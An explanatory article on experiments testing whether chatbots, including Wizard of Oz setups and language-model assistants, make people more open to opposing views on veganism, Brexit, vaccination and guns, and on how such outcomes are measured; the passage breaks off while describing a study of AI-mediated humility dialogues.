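# Can chatbots make people more open to opposing views? How the experiments are run and judged

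## What it means to become more open to an opposing view

Researchers in psychology and computer science have built chatbots that discuss controversial topics, including veganism, Brexit and COVID-19 vaccination, by giving users reasons for the side they reject. Most earlier work on machines that argue was about persuasion, and success meant that someone gave money to a charity, changed position or voted for the machine's side of a debate. The aim here is more modest. In *Opening up Minds with Argumentative Dialogues*, Farag, Brand and colleagues (2022) want conversations that "open up (rather than change)" people's minds. Being open to an opposing view, in this sense, means being ready to see that people on the other side have good reasons, without having to agree with them.

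The everyday word "open-minded" covers much more. Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025) note in *The Ideological Turing Test* that people use it for someone who does not judge those who disagree, who listens to evidence against their belief, and who will change their mind when the evidence calls for it. These qualities need not go together. Some research on ChangeMyView, an online forum where users invite others to argue them out of an opinion, reserved the word for users who did change their view. Farag and colleagues would also apply it to someone whose view had not changed. A claim that a chatbot "opened minds" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which questions the participants answered.

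### Five things a conversation might change

Martin, an invented participant, eats meat and discusses veganism for 15 minutes with a chatbot that argues for it. He answers the same questions before and after. Most of his answers are Likert ratings, which use an ordered scale, here from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). He rates warmth on a feeling thermometer, which runs from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

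| What might change | What Martin rates | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| His own position | "It is wrong to eat meat" | 2 | 2 |
| His belief that opponents have good reasons | "People who are vegan have good reasons for being vegan" | 3 | 5 |
| His judgement of their intelligence and morality | "People who are vegan are ignorant" | 2 | 2 |
| | "People who are vegan are immoral" | 2 | 2 |
| His warmth toward them | Feeling thermometer for vegans | 40 | 40 |
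| His general intellectual humility | "My beliefs may be wrong" | 5 | 5 |

Martin's change score, the rating after the conversation minus the rating before it, is +2 for good reasons and 0 for everything else. These answers are consistent with each other. He had thought vegans were following a fashion, but the chatbot told him how dairy farms separate calves from their mothers, and he can now see why that would put somebody off milk. He still plans to have a burger on Saturday, and he still finds vegans tiresome company. He never thought them stupid or wicked, so those ratings had little room to improve. He had always accepted that he might be wrong about things in general, so his humility rating stayed the same.

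Real people's answers on different measures can also diverge. Researchers distinguish affective polarization, which is dislike of people on the other side, from issue polarization, which is the extent to which political parties disagree over issues and what to do about them. Alam and Gill (2026) report in *Partisan Animosity as Blame* that the two are only moderately related, partly because groups can differ over the best remedy for a problem without hating each other. People's experience of an argument can also improve without their position changing. In an experiment reported by Silicon Canals, Li Li Hwangpo and colleagues compared two ways of introducing a counterargument. The first assured the other person that they surely want what is best, and the second named their likely reasons and called those reasons valid. The second had effects about twice as large on four measures of how the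 encounter felt, but neither moved opinions further than the counterargument alone.

The table puts intelligence and morality in the same row, and the case for grouping them is mixed. *People See Political Opponents as More Stupid Than Evil* reports the result in its title and suggests that making opponents look more rational may do more good than defending their morals. But even if "stupid" is the more common complaint, someone who thinks opponents unusually stupid will probably also think them unusually wicked. In *Intellectual Humility and Perceptions of Political Opponents*, Stanley, Sinclair and Seli asked 443 Americans about people who disagreed with them on abortion, the carrying of concealed guns or immigration. The correlation between the two judgements (0 would mean no relation, 1 a perfect one) was between 0.69 and 0.78.

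The same survey supports treating the remaining rows separately. Participants also rated their overall impression of their opponents from very negative to very positive, which is the survey's closest measure of warmth. Its correlations with the harsh judgements of intellect and character were negative but weak to moderate, from −0.17 to −0.39. Intellectual humility, the recognition that one's beliefs may be wrong, had correlations of −0.24 to −0.49 with those judgements, but was clearly related to the overall impression only on abortion. These figures compare different people at one moment, so they cannot show that a conversation which changes one rating will change another. Still, they make it risky to treat a measure of one as a measure of the others.

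People can come to think better of their opponents without hearing any argument about the issue. In two further experiments, Stanley, Sinclair and Seli told participants that people on opposite sides score about the same on measures of humility. Participants then disparaged their opponents less, and on at least one of the two issues they were more willing to befriend them.

### The case for showing people the other side's reasons

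The idea behind the chatbots comes largely from *Exposure to Opposing Reasons Reduces Negative Impressions of Ideological Opponents* (Stanley, Whitehead and colleagues, 2020), which suggested that people think badly of their opponents partly because they have not come across good arguments for the other side. Participants assumed that opponents were less likely than allies to have good reasons for their views. The more strongly participants believed this, the more likely they were to describe opponents as lacking intellect and moral character. When participants were given arguments for the opposing position, their impressions of the people who held it improved.

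Later researchers reused the questions as well as the idea. In the version that Brand and colleagues gave to meat-eaters, the central item is "To what extent do you agree that vegans have good reasons for their position?" Participants then rate how far they agree that vegans are ignorant, unintelligent and irrational (the intelligence items) and immoral, unethical and of bad moral character (the morality items). All answers are on a scale from 1 to 7. An improvement is a higher score on the first item and lower scores on the other six.

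Alam and Gill's theory of blame offers one explanation of why reasons should matter. They argue that blame depends on the beliefs and intentions that people infer behind an act. A man who talks over a woman looks contemptuous until the observer learns that he is deaf in one ear and did not hear her. Political opponents are mostly strangers, known through posts, polls and clips, so an observer has to guess at their motives and may well guess something discreditable. A good argument for the opponents' position gives the observer a better guess about why they hold it.

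Cause and effect could run in either direction in the second of Stanley and colleagues' findings. People who see no good reasons for a view may conclude that their opponents are fools, or people who already think their opponents are fools may never credit them with reasons. An experiment can help to separate these possibilities, and Alam and Gill describe a suitable one. Participants read about standardized testing in primary schools, mandatory body cameras for police or the use of animals in scientific research, and said whether they were for or against. The researchers then used random assignment, which means that chance decided who went into which group, so that the groups would be alike on average before reading further. One group read reasons for the opposing position. For example, an opponent of animal testing read that it had helped scientists discover life-saving treatments. Another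 group read reasons for their own position. The last group, in the control condition, read no reasons and served as a comparison. Those who read the opposing reasons came to think better of their opponents' morality and intelligence.

Martin's +2 needs the same kind of comparison, because he might have changed his answer no matter what he had talked about, or he might have guessed what the researchers hoped for and answered to match.

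The group that read supporting reasons is useful because it helps rule out the possibility that reading any sensible prose about an issue makes people more charitable. The design doesn't show whether people would also form kinder impressions on more heated subjects. Few people build their identity around standardized testing, and Stanley, Sinclair and Seli class it among the less contentious issues.

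The kind of reason also seems to matter. In one study from *Personal experiences bridge moral and political divides better than facts*, 177 participants read about people who disagreed with them on taxes, coal or guns. Some of these opponents based their view on personal experience, such as losing a job to new coal regulations, and others on facts they had read. On average, participants rated the first group's rationality at 4.78 and the second group's at 4.13. Whether this gap of 0.65 is large depends on how much individual ratings vary. The standard deviation, a measure of that spread, was about 1.27, so the standardized effect size, d, is 0.65 divided by 1.27, or 0.51. By convention, a d of about 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Personal experience also earned opponents more respect than facts did, though the effect was somewhat smaller (d = 0.38).

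### The worry that exposure backfires

The best-known contrary evidence comes from Twitter. Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018), in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, surveyed 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans who used the site at least three times a week. A week later, the researchers offered a randomly chosen part of each group $11 to follow an automated account for a month. The account retweeted 24 messages a day from politicians, opinion leaders, media organizations and campaign groups on the opposing political side, but held no conversations. Participants did not know what it would retweet when they signed up. The researchers paid extra to those who could answer weekly questions about its posts.

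Before and after the experiment, participants responded to ten statements about policy, which the researchers combined into a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative. Republicans who received the offer ended up 0.12 points more conservative than they would otherwise have been. That figure includes people who turned the offer down, so it probably understates the messages' effect on those who read them. For Republicans who answered every weekly question correctly, the estimate rises to 0.60 points, but only 53 people did so. Democrats became very slightly more liberal, but chance could easily explain the change.

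This result counts against the hope that exposure will bring positions closer together. It is less relevant to openness as defined above, because the scale measured people's own positions, the first row of Martin's table. A Republican could have become more conservative that month while also coming to think that liberals had better reasons than expected, and the policy scale would have captured only the first change. Bail and colleagues also caution that they could not identify what caused the shift, or rule out that participants were reacting to politics in general, or to elites, rather than to opposing views as such.

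Stanley and a different team found something similar using arguments instead of tweets. They gave people many reasons on both sides of an issue, and those who kept their original position often became more confident that it was superior. This greater confidence is also compatible with thinking better of opponents, but chatbot designers should expect to see it.

*Exposure to Extremely Partisan News from the Other Political Side Shows Scarce Boomerang Effects* tests the effect on feelings more directly. It included thermometer ratings, ratings of opponents' traits and a measure of how well participants felt they understood their opponents. On none of these did partisans who received the other side's news become more negative toward the opposing party or ideology. They did become more negative toward people who disagreed with them on several particular issues, including immigration. The result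 is therefore only partly reassuring, because the good-reasons question is about people who hold the opposite stance on one topic. Positions do not always harden, either. PoliSciData's *Watching Opposing News Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes* summarizes research in which exposure to the other side's news had the opposite effect from the one Bail found.

### How a chatbot differs from a feed or a human opponent

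A feed delivers messages that politicians and campaigners wrote mainly for their own supporters, and it does not adapt when a reader objects. A chatbot can respond to the objection, and its designer can decide how politely it does so, a choice that some evidence suggests matters. *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate* used large language models to produce counterarguments with different features and tested them on 3,231 people in Britain and the United States. Evidence-based counterarguments made people more open to other viewpoints than emotional ones did, and a respectful tone also helped. It made no detectable difference whether the argument came from a supporter of the participant's own party or of the other one, so if this holds more widely, a chatbot's lack of a party should make it little or no less effective.

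A chatbot may have an advantage over a human opponent because people can talk to it privately. *In a Polarized World, an Open Mind Can Hurt Your Reputation*, an article from Stanford's business school, describes experiments by Wheeler and Hussein in which participants judged a member of their own party who was willing to follow an opponent on social media. Between 55% and 60% thought the opponent immoral and also thought less of the party member. People who talk to a chatbot privately should avoid this loss of reputation, although the experiments did not test that.

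A chatbot is at a disadvantage because it is not one of the opponents. People tend to overestimate how extreme the other side is, and part of the value of meeting a real opponent may be discovering that they are more moderate and civil than expected. This would fit the result of *Cross-partisan discussions reduced political polarization between UK voters, but less so when they disagreed*. A chatbot set up to argue the other side will nearly always disagree with the user, and its politeness is not evidence of how vegans or Brexit voters behave. It may therefore do more to convince people that opponents have good reasons than to make them feel warmer toward those opponents.

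How much of the benefit comes from the machine itself is a separate question. In the research by Farag and colleagues, the "bot" was a student who typed the replies, with a stock of arguments and a list of polite phrases to draw on. One participant remarked that the bot was much nicer than the average human who asks such questions.

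## A complete experiment, from recruitment to result

The student who typed the bot's replies was one of five postgraduates Farag and colleagues hired to play the bot. Researchers call this a Wizard of Oz study, in which participants think they are talking to a machine but a hidden person, the wizard, writes the replies. The name comes from L. Frank Baum's novel, in which an ordinary man behind a curtain pretends to be a wizard. The method lets researchers test whether a conversation helps before they have software that can hold it, and they can later train the software on the wizards' replies. It is still in use. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) applies it to customer service and mentions work on how well language models can play the wizard.

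In *Opening up minds*, a blog post about the newly funded project, Stafford (2020) proposed using the wizards while the chatbots were still being built. That stage would also let the team choose a control condition and calculate how many participants a proper test would need.

The experiment ended up with four groups. In the first, 183 people talked to a wizard. Two groups of 150 talked to chatbots, one of which drew on a stock of arguments and the other on Wikipedia. The fourth group, of 50 people, talked to a chatbot about their holidays.

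### Who took part and what they answered

Participants came from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. They had to be fluent in English and have had more than 95% of their earlier work on the site accepted. They earned £3.75 for up to 25 minutes. People in the wizard group read that no one else would join their chat with the dialogue system and that nobody had fact-checked its statements. The first statement was false, as it has to be in this kind of study. The University of Sheffield's ethics board approved the data collection.

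The researchers determined each participant's side from behavior, asking whether the person was vegan, had received at least one dose of a COVID-19 vaccine, or had voted Leave or Remain in the Brexit referendum. Later questions were about people on the other side, so Martin, the meat-eater, would have rated vegans, and a vegan would have rated non-vegans.

Participants then answered Stanley and colleagues' seven questions about their opponents' reasons, intellect and morality, and answered them again after the conversation. They also rated the conversation on nine qualities, including how enjoyable, clear, persuasive, frustrating and boring it was.

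### What the wizards did

The wizards had instructions to help the participant understand the other perspective without trying to change the participant's mind. The conversations lasted 15 to 20 minutes and averaged about 15 turns. There were 73 conversations about veganism, 49 about Brexit and 61 about vaccination.

After each message from the participant, the wizard's screen showed 50 arguments from a prepared collection. The software picked them using TF-IDF, a standard method that scores an argument by the words it shares with the message and gives rare words, such as "calves", more weight than common ones, such as "people". The wizard could use one of the 50, search the whole collection by keyword, show only arguments for or against, or write something new. The list of polite phrases included openings such as "I see what you mean, but...".

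This equipment helped with delays caused by the wizard, since a wizard who can start from a ready-made argument has less to type. In *Wizard of Oz Experimentation for Language Technology Applications* (2024), 9 of 20 researchers who had run such studies mentioned delays of this kind, the most common complaint, and 7 mentioned the trouble of keeping the wizard hidden.

However, a good part of what participants in this group received came from the student wizards' own judgement and writing. About a third of the wizards' replies used no argument from the collection. When they did use one, they edited it about 75% of the time, and only 21% of the arguments they chose were among the software's top ten suggestions.

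Most of the arguments came from Kialo, a debating website that arranges them as a tree. The main claim is at the top, and users attach arguments for it (pro) or against it (con), then arguments for or against those, and so on. Each pro or con label describes an argument's relation to the one directly above it, but a wizard needs to know which side of the whole debate the argument supports.

Suppose the main claim is that everyone should be vegan. One person objects that vegans may run short of vitamin B12, and another replies that supplements are cheap. Kialo labels both arguments as con because each attacks its parent, the claim it responds to, even though the point about supplements helps the case for veganism. Farag and colleagues corrected the labels by working down from the main claim. An argument that supports its parent takes the parent's side in the main debate, and one that attacks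 its parent takes the opposite side, so the point about supplements becomes pro.

The rule mislabels arguments that attack a point without taking a side. A user might answer "vegan food is expensive" with "that depends on the country". The rule would count that reply as support for veganism. The researchers checked 60 arguments by hand and found that 43 were labelled correctly, 4 were labelled with the wrong side, and 13 were neutral. A wizard who read a badly labelled argument could skip it.

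Vaccination had the fewest arguments on Kialo. The researchers added 479 from participants in a study of anti-vaccination attitudes and 108 from research on chatbots that answer questions about vaccines.

### How the two chatbots worked

The Wikipedia bot was an existing system that writes each reply in two steps. First, a retriever converts the conversation into a list of numbers and looks for Wikipedia passages with similar numbers, which should be about similar things. Then a language model writes a reply word by word, using both the conversation and the passages. The system had learned to do this from conversations in which people based their replies on sentences from Wikipedia. Farag and colleagues made one change to the system, which was to have it pick each word at random from the likely ones, because it tended to repeat itself when it searched for the most probable reply.

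To make the argument bot, the researchers trained the Wikipedia bot further on the wizards' conversations. They used 123 of the 183 conversations for training and 15 to decide when to stop, and kept back 45 for testing. They also replaced Wikipedia with the Kialo arguments and the retriever with BM25, another method that matches words. An argument gained an extra point if a wizard had used it in the training conversations, if it contained one of the wizards' search terms, or if it shared words with the participant's latest message.

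None of these retrieval steps checks which side an argument supports. The bot had to learn from the wizards' replies to argue the other side, and it did so imperfectly. In one published chat about vaccination, the participant begins by saying that people should get immunized. The bot replies that certain ingredients help manufacturers make large quantities of vaccine quickly, which the participant takes as a point in the vaccines' favour. The bot raises an opposing view only in its next message, which mentions people who fear that the vaccines came too quickly to be safe.

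During training, the model received the conversation up to a wizard's turn and learned to produce the wizard's message. If the wizard had used a stock argument, the model also received that argument, so it could learn how a wizard turns one into a reply. If the wizard had written freely, the model received the argument that BM25 ranked highest. The actual experiment had no wizard to choose arguments, so the bot always received the one BM25 ranked highest.

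The bot therefore needed a way to ignore an argument that did not fit. The researchers gave it a number between 0 and 1, here called g, which it calculated from the participant's last message. Training pushed g toward 0 where the wizard had used an argument and toward 1 where the wizard had written freely. The bot then worked out how probable each possible next word was by blending two predictions:

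p(word) = g × p(word, ignoring the argument) + (1 − g) × p(word, using the argument)

Suppose Martin writes that cows need milking anyway, and BM25 finds the argument about separating calves from their mothers. The word "calves" might have a probability of 0.01 without the argument and 0.30 with it. If g is 0.2, the blended probability is 0.2 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.30, or about 0.24, and the bot may well bring up calves. If Martin had instead asked how the bot was and g had been 0.9, the blended probability would be about 0.04. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its words.

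Finally, the bot produced several candidate replies and ranked them. A candidate scored higher if its wording was close to the retrieved argument and lower if it resembled earlier messages in the chat. This ranking favours replies that stick to the argument, whatever the value of g. The researchers noticed that the bot relied heavily on arguments and did not ask questions as the wizards did, which may be partly due to this ranking.

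### The chatbot that talked about holidays

The control condition was meant to show how much ratings would change anyway, including because participants guessed what the researchers hoped to find and answered accordingly (a demand effect). Its 50 participants answered the seven questions about veganism, Brexit or vaccination, chatted with a small-talk bot about their holidays or weekends, and answered the questions again. A vegan, for example, would have rated non-vegans before and after chatting about a week in Spain.

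All three chatbots had 10 to 15 minutes with each participant, compared with 15 to 20 for the wizards, because the chatbots replied much faster. The mix of topics was nearly the same in every group. Veganism was the topic of 40% of the conversations in each, and the shares for Brexit and vaccination varied by about three percentage points.

### What changed

The table covers participants who answered the questions after the conversation. For morality and intellect, Farag and colleagues averaged the answers to the three questions and scored a less harsh judgement as positive. A higher number is therefore an improvement in every row of average changes.

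| | Wizards | Argument bot | Wikipedia bot | Control bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations with final answers | 120 | 150 | 150 | 50 |
| Good-reasons rating rose | 35.8% | 24.0% | 28.0% | 12.2% |
| Good-reasons rating stayed the same | 52.5% | 65.3% | 61.3% | 79.6% |
| Good-reasons rating fell | 11.7% | 10.7% | 10.7% | 8.2% |
| Average change, good reasons | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Average change, morality | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
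| Average change, intellect | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Most people did not change their good-reasons rating, even after talking to a wizard. Of the 120 people in the wizard group, 43 gave a higher rating afterwards and 14 a lower one. The wizards did better because more of their participants gave a higher rating. Among people whose rating rose, the average increase was about the same whichever chatbot or wizard they had talked to, between 1.3 and 1.5 points.

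The wizards' average good-reasons score was significantly different from the control group's, but neither chatbot's was. The researchers used a Welch t-test, which compares the averages of two groups without assuming that their scores are equally spread out. They counted a difference as significant if p was below 0.05, the usual threshold, which means that a difference at least this large would turn up less than one time in twenty if the two kinds of conversation had the same effect.

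Farag and colleagues nevertheless write that the chatbots' higher averages demonstrate "the ability of the two models to positively change people's attitudes". Their own test does not support this, but it does not rule out an effect either, because a modest effect is hard to detect with a control group of 50. (The control percentages fit 49 people, so one answer may be missing.) Stafford had planned a sample-size calculation, which would have helped here, but the published account does not include one. Both bots are far weaker than today's chatbots, so their results are a poor guide to what a current one could do.

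No group differed significantly from the control on morality or intellect. People who had talked about their holidays improved more on morality than those who had talked to either chatbot about the issue. The researchers point out that participants were already fairly generous on these questions beforehand, which left less room to improve.

### Enjoying the chat and being moved by it

Participants enjoyed talking to the wizards most, rating them 6.05 on average on a 7-point scale, compared with 5.13 for the argument bot, 4.77 for the Wikipedia bot and 4.24 for the control bot. They also found the argument bot clearer, more persuasive and less frustrating than the Wikipedia bot. The chatbots had 11 ratings, including two not used for the wizards (consistency and knowledge), and the argument bot did significantly better than the Wikipedia bot on 8 of them. But the two bots had almost the same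 effect on the good-reasons rating.

Within the wizard group, enjoyment was also unrelated to change in the good-reasons rating. Their Spearman correlation, which compares people's rank order on two measures, was 0.01. The correlation between change and persuasiveness was 0.16. The strongest correlation between change and any rating of the chat was −0.19, for finding it too complicated.

Features of the conversations predicted little more. The researchers tested the number of turns, the share of questions, the use of stock arguments and more than 20 markers of politeness. None had a correlation stronger than 0.18 in either direction. With 120 people, a correlation needs to be about 0.18 to be statistically significant by the usual test. Three of the nearly 40 correlations they examined reached that level, but about two would be expected to do so by chance alone, so it would be unwise to design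 a chatbot around any of them.

These results support the researchers' view that opening someone's mind is different from entertaining or persuading them. But some of the changes may have had little to do with what the bot said. In the printed excerpt from a Wikipedia-bot conversation, the bot says that it doesn't know about COVID-19. It then says that the World Health Organization recommends vaccination against typhoid and shingles, which it seems to confuse with the common cold. The participant had begun by saying that the vaccines were good for us, and the bot gives no reason in this excerpt for refusing one. The participant's good-reasons rating still went up. Farag and colleagues see this as a sign of such systems' potential, but it could equally be the kind of drift that made 12% of the holiday group's ratings rise.

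### Does the wizard result hold up?

The wizards' 0.35 is the experiment's one clear success. The most serious problem with that result is that 63 of the 183 people who talked to a wizard, about a third, have no final ratings. All 150 conversations with each chatbot have them, and Farag and colleagues do not explain the difference. If people who disliked the conversation were more likely to leave before the last questions, the ratings from the remaining 120 would make the wizards look better than they were.

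The ratings of the 120 people who answered rose by a net total of 42 points. If the missing 63 had all kept their original rating, the wizards' average rise would be 42 divided by 183, or 0.23, the same as the Wikipedia bot's. The wizards' lead over the chatbots could therefore come entirely from who stayed to answer. Their lead over the control group is harder to explain this way. To lower the wizards' average to the control group's 0.08, the missing people's ratings would need to have fallen by 0.43 on average, when only 14 of the 120 who answered lowered their rating at all. That seems unlikely, although a smaller fall might be enough to make the difference no longer significant.

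The size of the wizard group is a little uncertain, because Zhou, Farag and Vlachos (2024), in *An LLM Feature-based Framework for Dialogue Constructiveness Assessment*, count only 99 conversations with a human in a later, larger version of the data.

The longer chats are probably less of a worry. An extra five minutes might give people more time to reconsider, but they spent much of that time waiting for a student to type. Within the wizard group, the number of turns had zero correlation with the change in rating. This evidence is indirect, because it concerns turns rather than minutes, but it gives no reason to think the wizards did better because their chats were longer.

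How people ended up in each group is a bigger gap. Farag and colleagues do not describe random assignment to the four groups, and for two of them it can hardly have happened. The argument bot learned from the wizards' conversations, so most of those must have been over before anyone could talk to the finished bot. People who sign up in different weeks or months may differ, and public arguments about vaccines or Brexit may have changed in the meantime. Comparing each person's ratings before and after removes differences in where people started, but not in how ready they were to change.

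Five students held all the wizard conversations, about 37 each on average. One or two of them may have been unusually good at it, so five other students might get a different result. The published results do not separate the students, so readers cannot compare them to check this.

*Balancing Efficiency and Coverage in Human-Robot Dialogue Collection* (2018) mentions a more general objection to the method, from critics who doubt whether a conversation with a hidden human is a valid substitute for one with a machine. People do behave differently with machines, and a participant who believes that no human is listening may find it easier to concede a point. A hidden human may also be more tactful than any software of the time. Separating these influences would take another group who knew that they were talking to a person. *A Wizard of Oz Study Simulating API Usage Dialogues* (2021) points out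 that most Wizard of Oz experiments have no such group. This one had none either, so it can't show how much of the 0.35 came from the human's skill and how much from the participants' belief that they were talking to a machine.

The last difficulty affects all four groups, so it cannot explain why the wizards did better than the control, but it affects what the ratings mean. Behaviour is a rough guide to what people believe. Many people eat meat but suspect that vegans are right. Brand and colleagues, who worked with the same three topics, asked people how strongly they agreed with arguments on both sides. Vegans gave arguments for veganism an average of 6 out of 7 and arguments against it 2.27. Non-vegans gave the same arguments 4.55 and 4.49, so on average they were no more opposed to veganism than in favour of it.

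Vaccination has a similar problem. In the talk *Understanding the reasons for vaccine hesitancy*, Stafford (2026) described vaccine-hesitant people's attitudes as mixed and malleable. Someone might have had a single dose to keep a job and still distrust the vaccine. The experiment would have put that person on the vaccinated side and asked about the people who refused. When such a participant agrees that the refusers have good reasons, they may just be giving their own opinion.

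## Choosing the questions participants answer

Researchers can easily remedy that last difficulty by also asking participants for their own position before and after the conversation, on a scale instead of as a yes or no. They can then identify vaccinated people who distrust the vaccine, and people whose good-reasons rating rose because they changed sides.

Deciding on the main outcome is harder. Researchers should choose it before they collect any answers, since a study with seven outcomes has seven chances to find an effect by luck. The usual candidates are listed below, as they might appear in a study of Martin and other meat-eaters. The wording for topic-specific humility and perspective-taking is made up, and the rest follows published studies.

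| Measure | Sample wording | Choose it to learn whether people... |
|---|---|---|
| Good-reasons rating | "People who are vegan have good reasons for being vegan" | see sense in the other side's case |
| Character ratings | "People who are vegan are irrational" | judge their opponents less harshly |
| Feeling thermometer | Rate vegans from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm) | like their opponents more |
| Perspective-taking scale | "I try to imagine how eating meat looks to a vegan" | make an effort to see the other side's view |
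| Democratic reciprocity | "I respect the opinions of people who disagree with me on gun regulation" | will give opponents a fair hearing |
| Topic-specific humility | "My views on veganism may be wrong" | hold their own view on this topic less firmly |
| General humility | "I accept that my beliefs and attitudes may be wrong" | think differently about their beliefs as a whole |

### Ratings of opponents

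The good-reasons rating most closely matches this subject's definition of openness, so it is the natural main outcome for a chatbot that supplies arguments. It also has more room to improve than the character ratings. In the study by Farag and colleagues, 14.7% of participants already gave the most generous possible answer about their opponents' reasons before the conversation, compared with 24.1% for intellect and 30.5% for morality. The researchers suggest that the field needs new measures.

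The weak point of the rating is the phrase "good reasons", which has at least two readings. Martin might mean that veganism makes sense for someone who cares about animals as much as vegans do, which he could believe while still thinking vegans are entirely wrong. He might also mean that the reasons count against eating meat, including for him. A rise from 3 to 5 could reflect either view.

A rise also doesn't show that Martin could say what the reasons are. However, Brand and colleagues used a behavioural test of whether people could write arguments their opponents agreed with, and found that those who could were also more likely to credit their opponents with good reasons. The link was strong for veganism and barely detectable for Brexit.

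Character ratings suit a study of contempt, on a topic where participants start out judging the other side harshly. A milder rating doesn't necessarily mean that any argument had an effect, because people also soften when they merely learn that both sides score alike on humility. Participants may also give milder ratings out of politeness, since few people enjoy telling a researcher that strangers are immoral. This may explain some of the generosity that Farag and colleagues found at the outset.

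Feeling thermometer ratings depend heavily on whom participants picture. The standard version comes from the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of US voters. The interviewer introduces it as a way to rate "political leaders and other people who are in the news", according to an essay from the Hoover Institution. Researchers often use it for whole parties, and the political scientists Druckman and Levendusky found that people who answer questions about the other party picture its politicians more than its voters. People also express more hostility when the questions are about politicians. In the study *Who Do You Loathe*, Democrats on average rated ordinary Republicans 28% higher than Republican politicians, and Republicans on average rated ordinary Democrats 49% higher than Democratic politicians.

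The same problem arises outside party politics. "Vegans" could bring to mind a colleague who eats vegan lunches or a campaigner blocking the entrance to a steakhouse. If Martin pictures the campaigner for his first rating and the chatbot then describes the colleague, he may be rating a different person the second time. Researchers can avoid some of this by naming the group more precisely. *Measuring affective polarization* (2026), a review of the field, adds that results also depend on which kind of feeling is measured and whether an interviewer is present.

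Affective polarization is the gap between how warmly people rate their own side and how warmly they rate the other. If Martin, a meat-eater, gives meat-eaters 80 and vegans 40, the gap is 40 points. If the conversation leaves him annoyed with meat-eaters and he lowers their rating to 70, the gap shrinks to 30 even though his feelings about vegans haven't changed. It is therefore safer to report the two ratings separately.

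The thermometer is a good choice when researchers aim to reduce dislike or want to compare their result with the many existing studies that use it. However, Martin could warm to vegans because the chatbot was charming, and a single number can't show what kind of hostility has eased. *A New Measure of Affective Polarization* (Campos and Federico, 2026) replaces the single question with nine, which divide hostility into othering (seeing opponents as alien), aversion (disliking them) and moralization (seeing the division as one of good against bad). The questions concern political parties, so researchers studying veganism would have to rewrite them and check that they still work.

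### Trying to understand opponents, and letting them speak

Perspective-taking scales measure whether people say they try to see an issue as the other side does, or think it important to try. They don't measure whether people succeed, and success may not make them more receptive. The Association for Psychological Science's *Putting Yourself in Their Shoes May Make You Less Open* describes experiments in which participants imagined themselves in the place of someone who disagreed with them. They came up with arguments that appealed to that person's values rather than their own, which made the arguments easy to dismiss. When the other person shared their values, taking that person's perspective did make them more open. Listing arguments for the other side, the control task, also seemed to make people more open.

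A perspective-taking scale should therefore supplement the good-reasons rating, not replace it. The scale is useful for testing explanations of how a chatbot works, such as that it gets Martin to picture a vegan's day. *The Ideological Turing Test for moderation of issue-based affective animosity* (2025) treats perspective-taking as a skill to practise. Participants argue for a position that may not be their own, while judges try to tell who actually holds it.

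Democratic reciprocity is a less demanding standard than the good-reasons rating. It is the willingness to give political opponents the same right to express and advocate their views that one hopes to receive from them. Theorists of democracy developed the idea, and Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) used it in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* to judge an early experiment with a language model. The model helped people who disagreed about gun laws talk to each other, without arguing for any position itself.

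The experiment took place in October 2022 with GPT-3, which is now several generations old. The researchers paired 1,574 Americans online, matching people who wanted stricter gun laws with people who didn't. In randomly selected conversations, one partner had an assistant. On every other turn, it intercepted that person's message and offered three rewordings, which restated the partner's point, made the message more polite or acknowledged the partner's view ("I can see you care a lot about this issue"). People with the assistant could send a rewording, edit it or keep their original message, and they chose a rewording about two-thirds of the time.

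Afterwards, everyone answered four questions about people who disagreed with them on guns. People whose partner had received at least one suggestion scored 2.5 percentage points higher on democratic reciprocity than people in equally long conversations without the assistant. The difference was about 6 points when the partner had received all four planned suggestions, but only 44% of participants were in conversations that lasted that long, so the larger difference applies only to people who kept talking. Those who used the assistant themselves did not rate the conversation any higher, yet their reciprocity was about as high as their partners'. Opinions on gun laws changed no more than they did without the assistant.

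Nearly three months later, Argyle and colleagues found no sign that the effects had lasted.

The two questions the article quotes only loosely fit the definition. One is about respecting opponents' opinions, and the other is a perspective-taking question about the importance of imagining how things look to them. Someone could agree with both and still want to keep the other side off television. A researcher who cares about the right to be heard should add a question about it, such as whether a local library should let the other side hold a public meeting.

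Reciprocity is the better main outcome when the chatbot is meant to make disagreement more civil, or when the topic is one where participants would be right to find the other side's reasons poor. A rise in reciprocity wouldn't show that participants had come to see any merit in those reasons.

### Humility about one's own beliefs

The remaining measures are about the participant. If Martin agrees more strongly that his views on veganism may be wrong, the conversation has made him less sure of them. He may still think that vegans have silly reasons, and he may be less sure only because the chatbot confused him. This topic-specific humility is the right measure for a chatbot that aims to reduce overconfidence, for example by asking people to explain exactly how a policy they favour would work. Such exercises increase it more readily than they increase general humility, although the effects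 tend to fade or to stay within the topic.

General humility has a reputation for being hard to change. Mahjabin and Baten (2026), in *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, mention a five-week philosophy course that did not reliably raise it and a week-long philosophy camp that produced no measurable gain. Martin's fifteen-minute conversation about dairy farming is unlikely to do better, so general humility would be a poor main outcome for it. General humility suits a chatbot designed to change how people handle disagreement of any kind.

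Some researchers doubt that open-mindedness is a single general quality that can be measured. An older questionnaire on actively open-minded thinking includes statements such as "Changing your mind is a sign of weakness". Brand and colleagues cite one analysis, with 3,345 people, in which the questionnaire split into four dimensions, and another in which no set of its questions ranked people validly. They suspect that openness depends largely on a person's experience of a particular topic and is less of a lifelong trait than such questionnaires imply.

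Mahjabin and Baten set out to show that general humility can change. They recruited 400 Americans through Prolific and randomly assigned 200 of them to talk with GPT-4.1 about intellectual humility. They instructed the chatbot to convey three ideas: that everyone's knowledge has limits, that opposing views deserve an open hearing, and that people should change their beliefs when the evidence against them is strong. It replied in 20 to 40 words and ended each reply with one Socratic question, which prompts people to examine their own assumptions.

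The conversation had three four-minute stages. Participants first recalled the ideas and explained humility in their own words. They then applied the ideas to scenarios and examined their own responses. In the last stage, they invented or remembered a situation in which humility helps or a lack of it causes trouble. This order follows Bloom's taxonomy, a scheme teachers use to move pupils from remembering an idea to creating something with it. The other 200 participants spent the same time talking to the model about American healthcare, firefighters, or whether cats are better than dogs.

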